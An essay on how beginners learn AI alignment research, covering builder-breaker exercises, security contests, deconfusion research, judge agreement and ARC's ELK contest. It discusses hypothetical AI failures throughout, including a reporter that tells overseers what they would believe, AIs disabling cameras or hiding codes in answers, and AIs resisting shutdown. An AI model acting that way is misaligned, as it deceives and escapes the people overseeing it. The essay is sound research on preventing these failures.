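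A beginner can catch some mistakes without help. Christiano's story about an AI that simulates every atom failed because it contradicted itself, which a careful student could have noticed. Christiano thinks people get better at telling loose stories by repeatedly making them precise, as theorists do with algorithms. A theorist might suspect that an algorithm fails on a network made of two dense clusters with only two links between them. If anyone doubts it, the theorist can write down every point and link and work out exactly what the algorithm does. Nobody can do this for a story about the whole world, because too much happens in it. Christiano concedes that being able to check gives theorists a better-grounded sense of what counts as a hard case, but he sees the difference as one of degree, since theorists rarely write out the full network either.

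To try to understand the story about the AI that fools its cameras, one reader made everyone in it less intelligent. In this version, very dumb goblins build an AI as smart as an average human and reward it for assembling furniture. The goblins lose track of things they can't see, so the AI turns off the cameras, drags in finished furniture from the office next door, and collects its reward. This is a good way to practise because anyone can judge how a human could fool a goblin. But the reader still had to ask Christiano whether this version was a reasonable interpretation of his story.

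Learners outside a mentorship programme may have nobody to ask whether an idea is wrong. One amateur offered $1,000 on his forum profile to anyone who changed his view. Nobody claimed the money, though few people may have seen the offer. He suspected that critics have little to gain, because everyone expects an amateur's scheme to fail, so explaining in detail how it fails impresses nobody and may annoy the amateur.

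Even a scheme that experts can't break might not work. Christiano expects that theory will at best produce convincing arguments and some years of unsuccessful attempts to find a failure story, after which experiments could still turn up unexpected problems. Software security has records of what critics find and what they miss, but there is no track record of alignment schemes that survived this sort of criticism and were then used on a highly capable AI.

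### The Build It, Break It, Fix It contests

In 2015 and 2016, Parker, Hicks and colleagues ran three contests with 156 teams in total, which they describe in *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (2020). Each contest had three phases of about two weeks each. In the first phase, teams wrote a program to a published specification. The teams built a tamper-proof log for an art gallery's security system in one contest, a bank and a cash machine that communicate over a line the attacker controls in another, and a shared database with rules about who can read and change what in the last.

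In the second phase, teams read each other's source code to look for defects, and had to submit a test that exposed each defect they reported. For an ordinary bug, the contest software ran the test on the organisers' program and on the target, and accepted the report only if the organisers' program passed and the target failed. A team could prove a security flaw by, for example, revealing a secret bank balance. In the last phase, builders could repair their programs, and they won back points if one repair dealt with several reports.

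This feedback is close to ideal because it comes quickly, needs no expert, and is nearly always right within the limits of the specification.

| Contest | Bug reports submitted | Accepted | Accepted reports that builders fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallery log | 24,796 | 9,482 | 2,252 |
| Bank and cash machine | 3,701 | 2,482 | 966 |
| Shared database | 3,749 | 2,046 | 926 |

Over the three contests, the software accepted only 43% of the reports, even though the contestants averaged nine or ten years of programming experience and had the source code. Some of the rejected reports may have pointed to real bugs but included a badly written test. Still, contestants probably often thought they had broken a program when they hadn't. Players of the Alignment Game Tree may be wrong at least as often, and they have no software that checks their claims.

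Builders also ignored most of the feedback, fixing fewer than a quarter of the accepted reports in the first contest and fewer than half in the last, although each repair could win back points. Parker and colleagues guessed that teams far from the lead saw no reason to bother, and that students taking the contest as part of an online course stopped once they had enough points to pass. In the last contest, the researchers offered prize money to lower-ranked teams too, but found no sign that this made a difference.

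Votipka, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding security mistakes developers make*, reviewed 94 programs from these contests and an earlier one. They examined the 866 exploits that rival teams had submitted, then looked for other flaws themselves. Of the 182 distinct flaws they identified, the rivals had missed 42, even though an average of 27 teams per contest had been looking.

Programs with more exploits against them tended to have more flaws, with a rank correlation of 0.70. Some of this correlation is automatic, because a flaw that a rival exploited counts towards both totals. Still, a program that had survived many attackers was probably better than one that hadn't.

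The rivals exploited all but one of the 39 simple mistakes, such as a program that checks whether it has seen a message before but forgets to record new messages, but only 71% of the flaws where builders had misunderstood a security concept or left out a protection altogether. One team encrypted its log but didn't check whether the contents had been altered. An attacker could easily see this, but the data inside the log had to keep a particular format, so most attempts to tamper with it would have failed, and no rival produced a working attack. The flaws in alignment schemes are nearly all conceptual, so surviving criticism is probably weaker evidence of soundness for them than for software.

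Parker and colleagues reported that teams that had qualified as builders found about four more security bugs than other teams, after controlling for team size and contest. This might mean that building a system teaches people how similar systems fail, which would be a reason for beginners to play both roles. But teams weren't assigned at random, and most of the other teams had also tried to build a program and failed to qualify, so they may just have been weaker programmers.

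These contests are so useful because a contestant can test an exploit by running it. An alignment breaker usually can't do this, because the AI they are describing hasn't been built, and there is no AI known to be safe to compare it with. Christiano says that he can make the important parts of some stories exact, down to the formal language in which an imagined AI reasons and the order in which it searches for proofs, and then show why the AI goes wrong in a toy scenario. Such a scenario can show that a failure is possible in principle, but not that training would produce an AI of that kind.

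### Do courses in adversarial thinking work?

The contests also provide some discouraging evidence about teaching. About three-quarters of the teams that Votipka and colleagues studied had taken a series of online security courses. The lecture slides covered every protection the contest problems required, yet 55% of these teams left out at least one of the less obvious ones. Neither study found that the courses had a significant effect on how many flaws people introduced, and Parker and colleagues found no significant effect on how well they broke other people's programs.

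Votipka and colleagues suggest that people might learn more from an environment like the contest, where they practise and find out about their mistakes. This is plausible, and supporters of builder-breaker would hope it is true. The contests are an example of good feedback, but they don't show that it makes people better. Finding that out would take a study of how the same people do in later contests, which Votipka and colleagues left to future work.

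Researchers designing courses in adversarial thinking must first decide what to measure. *Teaching Adversarial Thinking for Cybersecurity* points out that the usual definition, the ability to "think like a hacker", is too simple a basis for deciding what students should be able to do by the end of a course. In *Teaching Game Theory to Improve Adversarial Thinking*, Hamman, Hopkinson and colleagues measured something narrower, students' ability to anticipate other people's strategic actions. They tested students before and after two hours of basic game theory and found a statistically significant improvement.

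So students seem able to learn at least one part of adversarial thinking quickly, though it may not be the part that breakers need most. A game theory problem lists the moves each player can make, whereas somebody attacking a real system or an alignment scheme has to work out what the possible moves are. A test given soon after two hours of teaching also can't show how long the improvement lasts.

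*Teaching the Security Mindset* (Schneier, 2012) discusses exercises in which students have to cheat. A reader suggested that a better experiment would be to take 20 students who did the exercise and 20 who didn't, wait a year, have them all develop a secure system, and see whose systems are more secure. The reader said that the people who proposed the exercise hadn't done this, and doubted that it would show much difference. A similar experiment with builder-breaker would need a way to grade alignment proposals in place of the security test.

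### Feedback in deconfusion

Deconfusion research has no equivalent of a failed exploit, but people who do it still find out they are wrong when a proof fails or a definition gives a silly answer in a case nobody had in mind when writing it. If the work goes well, the definition handles such cases and resolves an old paradox.

Logical induction, MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, provided all of these. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) treats each probability as a price. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a probability of 30% means a price of 30 cents. The reasoner sets new prices every day, and traders, which are reasonably fast computer programs, buy and sell at those prices. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

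For example, suppose that a simple program lists an endless series of statements, all of which have very long proofs, and the reasoner keeps pricing each statement at 50 cents. A trader could buy a share in each one and gain 50 cents whenever a proof turned up. Its profits would have no limit, so a logical inductor can't keep doing this. Its prices for such statements have to rise towards $1, even before their proofs are found.

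The requirement also deals with a version of the liar paradox. An example is the sentence "This sentence's price today is below 50 cents." If the reasoner prices it below 50 cents, it is true and the price looks too low, but if the reasoner prices it at 50 cents or more, it is false and the price looks too high. Over time, a logical inductor's prices for sentences like this approach 50 cents, until no trader can make money from the difference.

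Long proofs and sentences about prices aren't part of the requirement, so these results were good evidence that Garrabrant and colleagues had found a useful concept. The results weren't a complete surprise, since the researchers already had a fair idea of what a sensible reasoner ought to do. But unlike failure stories, they have been proved.

This feedback came slowly. MIRI was publishing on the problem by early 2015. In April 2016 its researchers had two algorithms that each solved part of it, and they announced logical induction that September. So full-time researchers waited well over a year to learn that they were on the right track, and other people had worked on probabilities for logical statements since at least the 1960s. Meanwhile, the MIRI researchers could find out within hours or days whether a particular proof worked. A newcomer can also get this faster feedback from Garrabrant's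 fixed-point exercises or by changing the program in the five-and-ten problem.

Cryptography shows how a new definition can improve the feedback that breakers get. The informal stories of early cryptographers gradually led to exact definitions such as *semantic security*, which requires, roughly, that an encrypted message give an eavesdropper with limited computing power no useful information about its contents. Suppose a method lets anyone encrypt messages and always encrypts the same message in the same way. An eavesdropper who knows that the message is either "yes" or "no" can encrypt both and see which one matches. Without a definition, people could argue about whether this counts as breaking the method, but it clearly violates semantic security. If deconfusion research produced an equally good definition of deception, builder-breaker would be much easier to learn.

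A proof still applies only to what its definitions cover. In the comments on *My research methodology*, Wei Dai asked why the history of cryptography didn't make Christiano more pessimistic about alignment, as it had made Dai. Christiano replied that, given a description of almost any real system with a supposed proof of security, he would expect to quickly think of possible attacks that the proof didn't rule out. This reassured him, because it suggested that theorists can see such gaps in advance if they look. It also means that a student whose proof succeeds has learned something about a mathematical model, but may have learned much less about the systems the model is supposed to describe.

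### When practice produces good judgement

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, a 2009 paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, concludes that people with long experience can trust their intuitions when two conditions are met. The environment has to be regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen, and people need enough practice and feedback to learn those cues. Kahneman was known for his work on errors of judgement, and Klein for studying firefighters and others whose snap decisions were often very good. They had set out to work out where they disagreed, and found that they mostly agreed.

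A fire commander can learn to sense when a burning building is about to collapse, because there are usually warning signs. Public information about a company is very little help in predicting how its shares will do, so a stock picker can spend decades at the job without improving. Kahneman and Klein warn that people can feel as sure of a baseless intuition as of a sound one, so confidence doesn't distinguish the two.

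Robin Hogarth, another psychologist, calls a learning environment *kind* if its feedback is prompt and accurate, and *wicked* if the feedback is missing, late or misleading. One of his examples is an early twentieth-century hospital doctor who was known for predicting which patients were about to develop typhoid. The doctor felt each patient's tongue with his fingers and didn't wash his hands between patients, so his predictions kept coming true because he was infecting people himself.

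Builder-breaker easily meets the condition about practice, since a learner can get through several rounds in a day. It is less clear whether its problems are regular enough. Someone who works only on ELK can check whether each new strategy would reward the human simulator as much as the translator, and will probably get quicker at this. Garrett and colleagues, whose tree covered a wider range of proposals, found that their criticisms mostly applied to one proposal each, which would give a learner few patterns to pick up.

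The worst-case standard helps with accuracy. A breaker only has to judge whether a story about how a scheme could fail is coherent and fits what people already know, which is far easier than predicting what will happen. Other people can dispute that judgement the same day, but the learner depends on who those people are. A student who always takes problems to the same mentor may end up good at predicting what the mentor will say rather than at judging the stories. The group also never finds out if it has rejected a good scheme by mistake, because nobody goes on to build the schemes it rejects. This is part of the worry that breaking steers people away from good ideas.

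Deconfusion research is a kind environment for learning to check proofs and a wicked one for learning to choose concepts. A student can learn to check proofs as any mathematics student does, through thousands of small corrections. But it may take years to find out whether a concept was worth working on, so a researcher might find out only a handful of times in a career. If the work comes to nothing, it is hard to tell whether the concept was bad or needed another year. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, an experienced researcher's confidence in a new concept deserves much less trust than their opinion of a proof.

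Votipka's doctoral dissertation compared how experts and non-experts look for software vulnerabilities. Both groups followed the same process, but they differed in the variety of security experiences they could draw on. If alignment is similar, beginners who already know the steps of builder-breaker would gain more from studying many old proposals and failure stories, including stories that experienced researchers examined and rejected, than from rehearsing the steps. Someone would have to collect these cases and record experienced researchers' verdict on each, which is possible only if the researchers agree.

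## Shared standards: whether judges agree on what counts as good work

If two experts give a beginner opposite verdicts on the same proposal, the beginner has learned little about it. A field has a *shared standard* if its judges, working independently, agree more often than they would by chance. The comparison with chance matters because judges who reject nearly everything will agree on most cases even if they have nothing else in common.

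### Measuring agreement

A common measure of agreement beyond chance is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 if the judges always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance predicts.

Suppose two judges read the same 100 alignment proposals, each passes 16, and they agree on 84. If each had passed 16% at random, they would still agree on about 73% of proposals, because they would both pass 0.16 × 0.16 = 2.6% and both reject 0.84 × 0.84 = 70.6%. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is therefore (0.84 − 0.73)/(1 − 0.73), or only about 0.40. The judges both passed only eight proposals, and each passed another eight that the other rejected, so an entrant who satisfied the first judge had an even chance of satisfying the second.

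For comparison, in 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a top machine learning conference, sent 166 submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed about whether to accept 43 of them. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reports that public discussion focused mainly on the committees agreeing on only around half of the papers they accepted. Committees choosing at random would have agreed on about a quarter.

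Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment at the 2021 conference with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23.0% of them, compared with 35.1% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.35. The kappa for 2014 was 0.31. However, 118 of the 2021 papers count as agreements only because their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the 2021 kappa is also about 0.31.

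Many of the disagreements were about borderline papers. The disagreement rate falls to 16.0% if a rejection and an ordinary acceptance count as agreement whenever either committee marked its decision as a close call. But in 24 cases, two unanimous committees reached opposite decisions. Agreement was worst on the papers that committees chose to highlight with a talk. One committee picked 29 papers and the other 25, with only three in common, barely better than chance. In a survey at the same conference, co-authors disagreed about a third of the time on which of their joint papers was better.

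These reviewers work in a large field with experiments and benchmarks, so a kappa of about 0.3 is a reasonable point of comparison for alignment theory. If judges of failure stories reached that level, they would agree about as much as machine learning reviewers do, but a newcomer would still often get a different verdict from a different judge.

### The ELK contest

ARC's contest in early 2022 was the largest test of whether outsiders could work to a builder-breaker standard. Entrants proposed ways to train an AI's reporter to translate what the predictor knows instead of simulating what a human would believe. Under the rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a proposal won if it handled every counterexample ARC had already described, even if a breaker could defeat it with a new one.

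ARC listed nine features of the hard cases. For example, the AI's model of the world could be far larger than any human's, the AI might be able to predict what a person would believe before working out the truth itself, and once it had tampered with the sensors, people might have no way to find out. A proposal had to work in a world with all nine features, or show that some were impossible or inconsistent with each other. ARC also told entrants that a breaker would often assume the model does exactly what minimises its training penalty.

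ARC paid $5,000 for any proposal that met its standard. It offered $50,000 for a proposal it hadn't considered if the proposal seemed promising enough or took a new idea to break, and amounts in between for other promising ideas, new counterexamples and useful clarifications. Entrants could send a rough outline and ask whether it might qualify.

The standard for winning could also become stricter during the contest. If several people submitted similar ideas, ARC might post the idea with a counterexample, which later entries also had to address. A proposal that would have won in January could therefore fail in February even if nobody had changed their mind about it.

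In the first round of its ELK contest, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded a total of $70,000 to eight of them (*ELK First Round Contest Winners*). The largest award was $20,000. ARC would also have given Holden Karnofsky $15,000, but he was ineligible because he was on its board.

By the end ARC had received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. About 16% of the proposals won a prize, and none won $50,000. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* groups most of the entries into families, each with a counterexample. The main ones were:

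| Strategy | ARC's counterexample | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Reward a reporter whose answers vary with what is really happening | The reporter uses the predictor's internal state as a random number, and describes a random world that would look the same to a person | Honourable mention |
| Penalise a reporter that would help another model predict what people believe | A human simulator whose workings are too scrambled for another model to use | Honourable mention |
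| Reward a reporter whose answers are useful to a second AI | The reporter hides a code in its answers | Prize if the proposal blocked simple codes |
| Penalise a reporter whose answers change a lot when the world changes a little | A tiny change in the predictor's internal state may stand for a large change in the world | Prize |
| Penalise a reporter for consulting too much of the predictor | Working out what a person will believe may take fewer parts of the predictor than working out the truth | Prize |
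| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | The best compression may keep only what a person would believe | Prize |
| Edit the predictor so that one answer changes, then check that the other answers still make sense | The edit sets off a hidden signal, and the reporter describes what a person would expect to see in the imagined situation | Prize |
| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | A predictor may begin to model the world in a new way, and simulating a human may be easier than learning to translate the new model | Prize |

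Under the fourth strategy, developers could try to catch the human simulator by penalising sudden changes in its answers. Suppose a thief holds up a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the diamond still in place. Over a series of attempts, the screen goes up in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until, say on the tenth attempt, it goes up between two frames and nobody watching can see it happen. The ninth and tenth thefts are almost identical, so an honest translator gives almost the same answers about both. The human simulator reports the diamond missing nine times and then reports it safe.

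To do this, they need to know when two situations are nearly the same. The obvious test, whether the predictor's internal states are close together, could fail because the predictor might store its knowledge as something like a list of sentences, where inserting the word "not" barely alters the list but reverses what a sentence says. The honest translator's answers would then also change sharply between close states, perhaps more than the simulator's.

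Although the game is informal, a reader can follow each objection and try to repair the proposal, and ARC gives a reason for its verdict. Entrants also seem to have understood the problem in much the same way. ARC was surprised by the number and quality of the entries, and by how many of them converged on approaches it had already considered. More than half the winners it listed used the third strategy, but they had all read the same report, which probably led them towards similar ideas.

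It is much less clear that other judges would have picked the same winners. In the third family, a reporter could hide its code in the wording of its answers, or in made-up answers to questions that people can't check. ARC thought such channels were essentially always available, so a proposal that failed this way got only an honourable mention, worth $1,000. Some entrants blocked these codes by allowing only a few possible answers and requiring them to be consistent. ARC replied that the reporter could still encode information in facts the other answers left open, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. But it thought this counterexample needed a substantial extra assumption, so these proposals earned a prize of at least $5,000. The award thus depended on how much ARC thought a counterexample assumed, and another judge could reasonably have set a different threshold.

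A similar question came up with the fifth family of proposals, for which ARC had a counterexample that wasn't technically on its list but had the same structure as one that was. ARC found it "a little bit ambiguous" whether such a proposal should win. It rarely had to decide, because most of these proposals contained other ideas that took a more complicated counterexample to defeat.

One entrant publicly disputed a verdict. ARC had grouped his proposal with a family it objected to because of hidden codes, but he argued that this objection didn't apply and that his proposal had no known counterexample. After several exchanges, ARC's respondent realised they had been looking at a different submission by the same person. The respondent agreed that the right one looked more promising than the versions that hidden codes defeat, and suggested another objection, similar to one already on the list,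 but hadn't fully worked it out. The rule gave them something precise to argue about, which is useful for learning, but it didn't settle the verdict.

ARC wrote the rule, produced the counterexamples and decided who had met the standard. It acknowledged making "many fuzzy judgment calls", and its standards differed slightly between the two halves of the contest. The results therefore show that one group could apply its own rule to nearly 200 proposals, but they give no estimate of kappa. Estimating kappa would require a second group to judge the same entries without seeing ARC's decisions. The two judges in the invented example each passed 16% of entries, as ARC did. If the second group agreed with ARC as often as those judges agreed with each other, half of the winners would change.

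### Contests with broader questions

People could submit any kind of work on alignment to the AI Alignment Prize, which Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev ran from 2017 to 2019 with money from Christiano. After the first round, the three declared it a success in *From Announcement* and tripled the planned prize money to $15,000. But the four rounds drew 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries, and the organisers then ended the prize.

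One of the two first prizes in the last round, worth $7,500, went to *Embedded Agency*, which contains the five-and-ten problem and is one of the purest examples of deconfusion. The other went to Alexander Turner's work on penalising an AI for its impact on the world. The organisers clearly thought they could compare a clarified concept with a proposed technique, but newcomers had no equivalent of ARC's list to check a draft against.

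Readers of Mowshowitz and Slepnev's *Announcement AI alignment prize round 4 winners* (2019) discussed why participation had fallen. One organiser thought the prize offered too little money and prestige, and that the novelty had worn off. One reader suggested that newcomers had tried early on and given up when they saw how polished the winning entries were, and said he had felt this himself in round two. Others felt the money mostly went to people who would have done the work anyway. Another reader thought this was acceptable at first, because people need to see prizes paid reliably before they put months of work into an entry, and that might take more than a year.

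None of these explanations involves unclear standards, so the decline is weak evidence that vague criteria drive people away. The ELK contest drew far more entries, but it ran several years later and offered much more money. It may also have helped that ARC paid at least $5,000 for every proposal that cleared its bar, so beginners didn't have to beat professionals. The organiser who had suggested ending the earlier prize came to think that beginners need "gradual rewards, not one-shot high stakes".

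The AI Alignment Awards, whose results appeared in 2023, were somewhere in between. They set two problems. One was goal misgeneralization, in which an AI learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but diverges from it later. The other was corrigibility, in particular how to build an AI that doesn't resist being shut down. *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* reports 118 submissions and seven main prizes of $5,000 to $16,000. Four people judged the first round, including Langosco, who wrote the builder-breaker exercise. Soares, Wentworth and Richard Ngo judged the second.

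The announcement gives one judge's comment on each winner, rather than separate scores from all three final judges. The judges praised quite different things. Wentworth said that Thane Ruthenis's proposal, which won $11,000, wasn't particularly promising but showed an unusually strong understanding of one part of the problem. Ngo praised a paper that used language models to write tests of other language models, because it provided useful data. Soares praised Maximilian Snyder's proof that two desirable properties of an AI conflict. The proof also won $11,000.

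Snyder's two conditions are easy to state. First, if two actions are equally likely to lead to shutdown, the AI should prefer the one with the higher expected score. Second, if one action scores higher than another when shutdown happens, and also when it doesn't, the AI should prefer it, even if the two actions make shutdown more or less likely. This second condition prevents the AI from paying to influence whether it gets shut down. Here is a case, with invented numbers, in which the conditions conflict:

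| Action | Chance of shutdown | Score if shut down | Score if not | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 90% | 2 | 12 | 3 |
| C | 10% | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| D | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |

The first condition requires the AI to prefer A to B and C to D. The second requires it to prefer B to C, because 2 is greater than 1 and 12 is greater than 11, and D to A, because 11 is greater than 10 and 1 is greater than 0. An AI that meets both therefore prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. These preferences are circular, so an AI with sensible preferences can't meet both conditions.

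Anyone who checks the table will reach the same verdict. But Soares valued the result for a different reason, which was that people could ask of any proposed solution which condition it gives up. He also noted that impossibility results have revealed ways forward in the past. Judges who agree that a proof is correct may still disagree about how useful it is, or whether it deserves as much credit as a good explanation of why a problem is hard.

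### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

Contest judges have to give one verdict on a whole proposal, and they might agree more if they rated smaller pieces of reasoning. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) tried this in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, using questions that have no accessible right answer and no accepted method for finding one, but on which arguments still help. They expected people to agree more about whether an argument is good than about what conclusion to draw, especially if everyone can see the claim the argument responds to.

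The dataset contains 951 critiques of short texts on AI safety, decision theory, ethics and other subjects. Six people supplied a total of 1,458 ratings. They rated a critique from 0 to 1 on how central its target is to the text, how strongly it attacks that target, how correct and clear it is, how much of it is irrelevant, whether it sticks to one issue, and how good it is overall.

One of the texts is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of her beliefs are true, so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. The premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and one can report a moral belief without sharing it. Another critique is that the second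 premise isn't purely factual, because calling all her beliefs true includes endorsing her moral ones. The same raters gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1. The mistake in the first critique isn't obvious to everyone, since the language model Claude Opus 4 rated that critique's strength at 0.9.

Four raters gave overall scores between 0.27 and 0.35 to a critique of approval voting, a system in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like. They agreed less about the critique's strength, which they rated from 0.55 to 0.94, and the person who gave 0.94 also gave nearly the lowest rating for centrality. Multiplying each person's strength and centrality ratings narrows the range to between 0.21 and 0.34. Cooper and colleagues recommend using this product because it can be unclear whether a weakness makes a critique less strong or less central.

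These examples are encouraging and suggest that some apparent disagreement is about how to fill in the form. But two examples are too few to estimate agreement across the dataset, and the raters used the same detailed rubric. They also discussed their largest disagreements and could add a revised rating afterwards, although the dataset keeps the original. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques and the next most active rater did 211, so most of the dataset depends largely on one person's judgement. Cooper and colleagues say that some subjectivity remains.

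Later work has treated that judgement as the correct answer. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), language models rate 747 of the critiques and are scored on how closely they match a single reference rater. A model with a perfect score would have learned one person's standard, which another expert might not share.

The dataset could still help beginners. Cooper and colleagues built it to make AI better at this kind of reasoning, but a learner could rate a critique, look up the experts' ratings and try to explain any difference. Where several people rated the same critique, the learner could also use the spread of their ratings to judge how seriously to take a small difference.

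### Christiano and Yudkowsky on what is strange

People can agree on every failure story and still disagree about what the stories mean. In the original version of *My research methodology*, Christiano described deceptive, uncorrectable AI as "an extreme and somewhat strange failure mode" that developers should be able to avoid whatever the empirical facts turn out to be. Yudkowsky called this a bizarre way to describe what they both agreed was the default result of optimising hard for almost anything, such as making paperclips.

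Yudkowsky worried that newcomers in particular might conclude that it is safe to train a giant model to produce outputs that people rate highly, reasoning that a strange failure would need unusual extra code. He thought Christiano was tacitly assuming safety techniques that nobody could yet describe in enough detail for an ordinary programmer to start coding them.

Christiano changed the wording because two people had found it misleading, but he defended the idea. He gave the example of a malicious compressed file that, when opened, makes a computer record everything its owner types and send it to a stranger. In one sense this is the default for carelessly written software, but it is so different from what the programmer wanted that careful programming should be able to rule it out, whatever the facts about compression turn out to be. He also denied that "our attempts to build useful AI will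 lead to disaster" follows from "most things one could optimise for lead to disaster".

A third commenter compared this to bridges. Most possible bridge designs would fall down at once, yet it is safe to bet that a newly finished bridge will stay up. The reply was that this depends on someone being able to sketch a bridge that stays up, which nobody can yet do for alignment.

Neither side disputed Christiano's counterexamples. Under the worst-case standard, a plausible failure story rules out a scheme whether the failure is the expected outcome or a rare accident, so Christiano and Yudkowsky could judge a set of proposals identically. They disagreed about how likely developers are to succeed. Christiano was more optimistic about new alignment techniques and thought they might remove 25–50% of the total risk. But he attributed more of the disagreement to his belief that improvised methods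 would probably work long enough for early AI systems to change the situation completely.

So a beginner could learn ARC's standard for breaking schemes without choosing between these views. Choosing what to work on is harder, because a researcher who expects improvised methods to keep working for a while has more reason to pursue partial solutions than one who doesn't. Some people also reject the worst-case standard itself. One reader of ARC's contest results argued that training data is always consistent with many possible models, so a solution has to rely on some assumption about the model's structure. In this reader's view, demanding a method that works for every model rules out the most promising directions.

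### From informal stories to definitions

Cryptographers had a similar problem with standards until definitions such as semantic security replaced their informal stories. Zero-knowledge proofs, for example, let one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Christiano points out that researchers worked on these proofs with intuitive ideas of "cheating" and "learning" before they could define either term. He says cryptographers still sometimes go back to stories when they need a new notion of security.

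The analogy helps because it separates agreement about cases from agreement about a definition. People could presumably agree that an eavesdropper who reads the whole message has learned a secret long before they had a definition that covered subtler leaks. They could then reject any proposed definition that got the clear cases wrong. If alignment researchers already agree on many failure stories, they can test a definition of deception in the same way. If they don't, two researchers may reject the same definition for opposite reasons. An experiment like the one at NeurIPS, with two groups separately judging the same failure stories, would help show whether researchers agree.

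The analogy may also be too optimistic. Most of theoretical computer science passes through the informal stage quickly and then works with precise definitions, whereas Christiano's "plausible story" was still vague when he wrote in 2021. He admitted that this would make it much harder to interest traditional theorists. He attributed part of the difference to their taste, since theorists have become less willing to work on things that are hard to formalise, and academics tend to pick problems they expect to solve. Because very few people were working on alignment in his way, he thought it was unclear whether the field had already gone without definitions for much longer than a new area normally needs to.

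## Whether builder-breaker practice leads on to deconfusion

Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, thinks alignment researchers can get from informal stories to precise definitions, as cryptographers did, by playing builder-breaker. If he is right, builder-breaker and deconfusion are stages of one activity, and a beginner loses little by starting with the one that is easier to learn. But the field could go through both stages without any one researcher learning to do both.

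### Demski's argument

In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Demski treats the game as cooperative. Both players want to know which plans could work. The builder mainly guards against throwing out a good plan, and the breaker against keeping a bad one. They are looking for the kind of safety argument that Yudkowsky's security mindset demands. Demski's case that this search leads to deconfusion goes roughly as follows:

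1. The builder describes a plan in ordinary English, and the breaker replies with an equally informal failure story. A helpful breaker picks a story that sinks as many similar plans as possible.
2. The builder repairs the plan, either by arguing in more detail or by stating an assumption that had been implicit. Both make the plan more precise.
3. Eventually the breaker may have only fiddly technical objections. This is a good sign, because a breaker who thought the whole plan was doomed should have told a story showing why. The players now have to make the plan more formal before they can judge it.
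4. They get stuck, because the plan depends on words they can't define. Demski's examples are "optimization", "agent", "values" and "beliefs", which he says come up again and again.
5. Deconfusion is work on those words.

On this account, MIRI and Christiano both want a clearly stated problem. MIRI tries to state it first, while Christiano expects it to become clear through repeated attempts at partial solutions. Demski advises caution in applying this description to the real MIRI and Christiano.

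Repairs make a plan more precise almost by definition, but we need evidence to tell whether the same few words keep turning up. Garrett and colleagues found that many branches of their problem tree ended at agency or optimisation. However, their training may have led them to this result, because they were studying under Wentworth, whose exercises already used those words.

If Demski is right, the builder-breaker game can give beginners a concept worth defining and a way to test their definition, both of which they would otherwise need from a mentor. They can test the definition by checking whether it works in the plan that uses the concept.

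### From a plan to a word

Demski suggests that players use the builder-breaker game to look for a way to avoid an AI catastrophe, continuing until they have a vague but plausible plan in English. They then ask which terms they must define before they can judge the plan, try to define those terms technically, and see whether the definitions depend on further unclear concepts.

The group that wrote *Alignment Game Tree* left one branch just where this exercise would start. The plan is an "energy/effort penalty", and the only reply is a question about how to operationalise it. They could have continued like this. Suppose a small shop uses an AI to raise its sales, and the developers deduct points for the energy it uses, on the theory that taking over the world is hard work. The breaker compares a harmless plan with three bad ones, using invented numbers:

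| The AI's plan | Energy its own computers use | Change in the world's energy use |
|---|---|---|
| Write a better advertisement | 1 | +2 |
| Trick a cloud company into running a million copies of the AI | 1 | +1,000 |
| Cut the power to every rival shop | 1 | −1,000 |
| Trick every rival into signing over the business | 1 | +2 |

If the builder penalizes the AI only for the energy its own computers use, all four plans get the same penalty. If the builder penalizes the change in the world's energy use, the copies get a large penalty, but the AI gets a bonus of 1,000 for the blackout. Penalizing the size of the change in either direction removes that bonus. The last plan still gets no larger a penalty than the advertisement, because the rival shops stay open and use the same electricity under a new owner.

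So the builder was really worried about how strongly the AI steers events, not about energy. Steering is one meaning of "optimisation", so that is the word to define. The builder might measure it by how unlikely the outcome would have been without the AI, counting how many times 1 must be halved to reach that probability. The advertisement scores 2 if the shop had a one in four chance of reaching the same sales anyway, and the takeover scores about 30 if the shop had a one in a billion chance of owning all its rivals.

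This gives sensible answers for the shop, but any outcome is extremely unlikely if described in enough detail, even an ordinary day on which the AI did nothing. The builder could group outcomes by counting all those that serve the AI's goal at least as well as what happened, but then needs to define what it means for an AI to have a goal. The builder also needs to say what would have happened without the AI. An AI that has to work this out about its own actions is in the same position as Emmy in *Embedded Agency*.

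In a few moves, a crude plan about electricity has led to two concepts that deconfusion researchers study. But a learner who had never heard of Emmy might think "without the AI" was clear enough and stop there. The game probably helps people find unclear words more if they already know which words cause trouble.

Players can also go wrong once they have the word. *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects*, which Wentworth wrote after giving feedback on his summer 2022 participants' ideas, contrasts people who stay abstract and never produce a workable definition with people who adopt a makeshift one too early. The builder who charged for electricity made the second mistake, which a breaker can correct quickly with a few cases. A breaker can do much less for someone who never commits to a definition, because there is nothing to test.

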